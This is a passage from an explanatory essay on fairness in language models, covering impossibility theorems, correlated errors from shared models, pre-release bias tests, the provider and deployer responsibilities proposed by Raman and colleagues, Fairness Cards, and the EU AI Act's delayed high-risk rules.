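| Content producers | – | Paying or crediting sources | Fair exposure when users visit no source |
| Many settings | No useful rule has demographic parity in every population | Testing hundreds of tasks and populations | Error rates before anyone chooses a task and population |
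| Information needed elsewhere | – | Changing a model's parameters for one use only | Which information a use should ignore |
| Combined systems | Fair parts can make an unfair whole | Testing each whole system | Which final outcome should be fair |

The two proved results show that a developer cannot guarantee that a useful model will satisfy demographic parity wherever people use it, or that a system built from fair parts will be fair. Neither shows that any particular use is unfair, and the trade-offs in the table could shrink as methods improve.

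At least one new framework seems to extend to language models. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, and proves that the reward model's fairness carries over to the finished model. In tests with three language models, the method significantly reduced biased answers on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, while preserving quality. These results count against the claim that no framework can work, but the guarantee covers only the constraints that a developer chose in advance and does not make a bank's loan decisions fair.

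### A model that adapts to its context

Anthis and colleagues suggest a possible answer to part of their own argument. A sufficiently capable model might one day follow a general instruction to be fair as the context requires. It could use gender when editing an email and disregard it when assessing a loan, so nobody would have to remove information about gender. They also warn that a model used to enforce fairness could reinforce its own blind spots, especially those its developers do not yet understand.

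Adaptation would help most when the difficulty is recognising what a request calls for, as it was with Gemini's images. Wang, Phan and colleagues say in *AI's Fairness Problem* that one has to judge whether treating groups differently would be harmful discrimination, a realistic description or a fair response to past oppression. More capable models will probably be better at this, although people will still disagree about some of the answers.

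In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale and Palomba (2026) tested an early system of this kind, in which several AI agents check a model's answer for unfairness and revise it before the user sees it. The system's answers met its fairness requirements in all eight combinations of models they tried. This is encouraging for correcting stereotypes and other faults visible in a single answer.

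Group criteria are harder because one answer doesn't reveal a false positive rate. But a model with access to a hospital's records could calibrate its scores and choose thresholds, as a statistician would.

Calibration and the balance conditions would still conflict, though. An adaptive model can only choose between them, and somebody has to decide whether its choice was right. Lechner and colleagues' theorem also applies to a model that adapts to each request but knows nothing about the population, because such a model is still a single rule.

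Adaptation is therefore a reasonably good answer to the premise about removing information, but only a partial answer to the premise about many settings. It does not affect the 2016 and 2017 impossibility theorems.

### Whether one model has to be fair everywhere

A loan applicant needs the bank's decision to be fair, whether or not the same model writes fair personnel memos in another country. The bank needs evidence about its own applicants rather than about 1,600 settings. A guarantee of fairness across all uses would matter mainly to a developer who wanted to advertise a model as fair, or to a regulator who wanted to approve a model once for every use.

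Such a guarantee does seem out of reach. Anthis and colleagues conclude that certifying a language model as generally fair is not feasible, and they recommend pursuing fairness in particular uses instead. Their premises support this conclusion well, though it is much weaker than the claim in their title.

One concern does extend across settings. Raman and colleagues point out that when many organisations use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose ten employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the tools make independent errors, a suitable applicant has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%.

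Each employer's error rates are the same in both cases, so auditing the ten employers separately could not distinguish the cases. To detect the difference, someone has to know that the employers share a model.

### Claims that someone can check

A fairness claim about one setting can be specific enough to test. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to flag patients likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Among 3,000 men and 3,000 women who were not readmitted, the model flagged 20% of the men and 22% of the women. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 0 and 4 percentage points. The hospital can therefore say that, for this model version, prompt and threshold, the false positive rates of its male and female patients differ by less than 5 percentage points.

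This claim does not cover other hospitals, other groups or other criteria. Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that organisations should keep several conflicting criteria in view and set a tolerance for each, because the criteria reflect different values. For the hospital, that would mean also reporting the false negative rates and the calibration of the scores. But the hospital would still have to decide which gap to reduce when reducing one increases another.

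*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that no audit can establish with certainty that a model is fair, because the result depends on which measures and groups the auditor considers.

Before release, a developer does not have the hospital's patients, but it can still run useful tests.

| Test before release | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same request with different names | Whether names change the answers | Error rates among real people |
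| Refusals of similar requests about different groups | Whether some groups get less help | Whether the refusals were justified |
| Questions on which groups should be treated differently | Whether the model recognises relevant differences | Questions on which values differ |
| Scores on past cases with known outcomes | Calibration and error rates in those data | The same measures in other populations |

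Fairness tests should pay more attention to refusals. If a model refuses many requests about one religion, a test of only its completed answers will miss the problem. A model can also pass a test by declining to answer. On the questions from Boufaied and colleagues that lacked enough information, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 always gave the correct answer, "unknown". This result is weak evidence of what the models would do if an employer required them to choose.

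The last row of the table comes closest to the theorems. A developer that expects people to use its model for hiring or lending could publish results for a few datasets from those fields. Users could learn about large errors from these results and use them as a starting point for their own tests, though the results would not be guarantees.

### Providers and deployers

Raman and colleagues propose a division of responsibility between providers and deployers that takes account of what each knows. Providers make a general-purpose model available to others, whether or not they developed it. Deployers build the model into a product or use it within their own organisation. One company can be both.

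Providers control the model but often do not know how others will use it, so Raman and colleagues do not ask them to guarantee equal results for every group. They want providers to fix obvious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive, and to study which biases survive later stages of training. They also want providers to disclose who uses their models and for what. Without this information, a provider and a deployer can each blame the other for a discriminatory result, and nobody can detect mistakes that many employers share.

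Deployers are closer to the people affected, so Raman and colleagues ask them to report how they use the model, whether they have modified it and how it personalises its answers. They also want deployers to collect information about users' social groups, where this is safe, so that evaluators can find out whom the system serves badly. Some users, such as non-citizens and gay people, may have good reason not to share this information, so the proposal calls for limiting collection and restricting access.

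The proposal also includes a mix of evaluations, because each kind misses some problems. Benchmarks can find problems before release but depend on guesses about how people will use the model. User reports reveal problems that occur in practice, but only those that users notice, and a person rejected by a hiring tool rarely knows how it treated other applicants.

Raman and colleagues prescribe procedures rather than results. They reject general rules such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. Their position is sensible for a model with unknown uses, but less convincing once a deployer has chosen a task. A bank with records of past loans can choose a fairness criterion and a tolerance, so asking it only to collect information would demand too little. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure does not guarantee accountability and that market pressure alone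 is insufficient.

They also argue that regulators should examine whole systems, including the people who act on a model's output. New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted systems with human oversight, although research has found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. Dwork and Ilvento's results support this argument, since testing the model alone cannot show whether the whole system is fair.

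### Fairness Cards

The most direct published reply to Anthis and colleagues concerns how to report fairness tests. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute to them the view that local control should replace global evaluation, and argue that if fairness depends on context, people need comparable evidence about how a model behaves in different contexts. This argument does not dispute any of the five premises, and Anthis and colleagues also call for evaluations of particular uses. The two groups disagree mainly about how far to standardise the reports.

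Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a standard report to accompany any model, product or research paper that makes a fairness claim. The card identifies the model and its intended use, the harms and groups considered, and how the evaluators ran and scored the tests. It also describes any attempts to reduce bias, their trade-offs, and how the company will monitor the system after release. For a commercial product, the card must cover the system that customers use, including its safety filters, not just the underlying model.

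The experiment on stereotyped words from the previous section shows why the test procedure matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The table gives the share of texts containing stereotyped words for the religion-gender group with the highest share.

| Type of text | Highest share for any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
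| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on an incident at work | 13% |
| Personnel memo | 4% |

The results vary by chance as well as by type of text. With the same prompts, the highest share ranged from 9.4% to 12.5% between runs. A card that reported only "stereotyped words: 4%" would be accurate but misleading.

Fairness Cards would make this kind of selective reporting easier to detect but would not prevent it. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose prompts that flatter its model, and that cards cannot settle which harms matter. Cards also do not directly address decisions about jobs, credit or services. The measures they require cover stereotypes, refusals and consistency between paired prompts, but not calibration or error rates. A bank would have to add those, which are probably the most important measures for its purposes.

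### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates the model from its use. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately. The updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It mostly requires documenting the model and giving information to companies that build on it, and it adds duties for the most capable models.

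The stricter rules on bias apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and assessing credit. Their providers must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model can therefore have duties that the model's developer does not. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer that substantially modifies a model may also take on a provider's duties.

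These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing it were late. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July. The new starting dates for the high-risk rules, according to European Parliament Research, are:

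- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The amendment also makes some fairness tests easier to carry out. EU privacy law specially protects data on race and religion, among other categories, and the Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This removes a legal obstacle for a bank that wants to compare error rates by race, but the bank still has to obtain the data.

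The Act does not name or require any group criterion, such as calibration, predictive parity, error-rate balance or demographic parity, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. Its rule on training data is also flexible. As Raman and colleagues describe it, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, but what counts as sufficiently representative depends on the use.

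The impossibility theorems therefore do not prevent compliance with the Act. Most systems cannot achieve both calibration and error-rate balance, which is a good reason not to require both of every high-risk system. The drawback is that two companies could test the same hiring tool against different criteria and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is biased.

Technical standards could narrow that choice by specifying what companies should measure and report for each use. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, and the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For now, a company that builds a hiring tool on a language model has to choose a criterion itself and be able to explain why it suits hiring.
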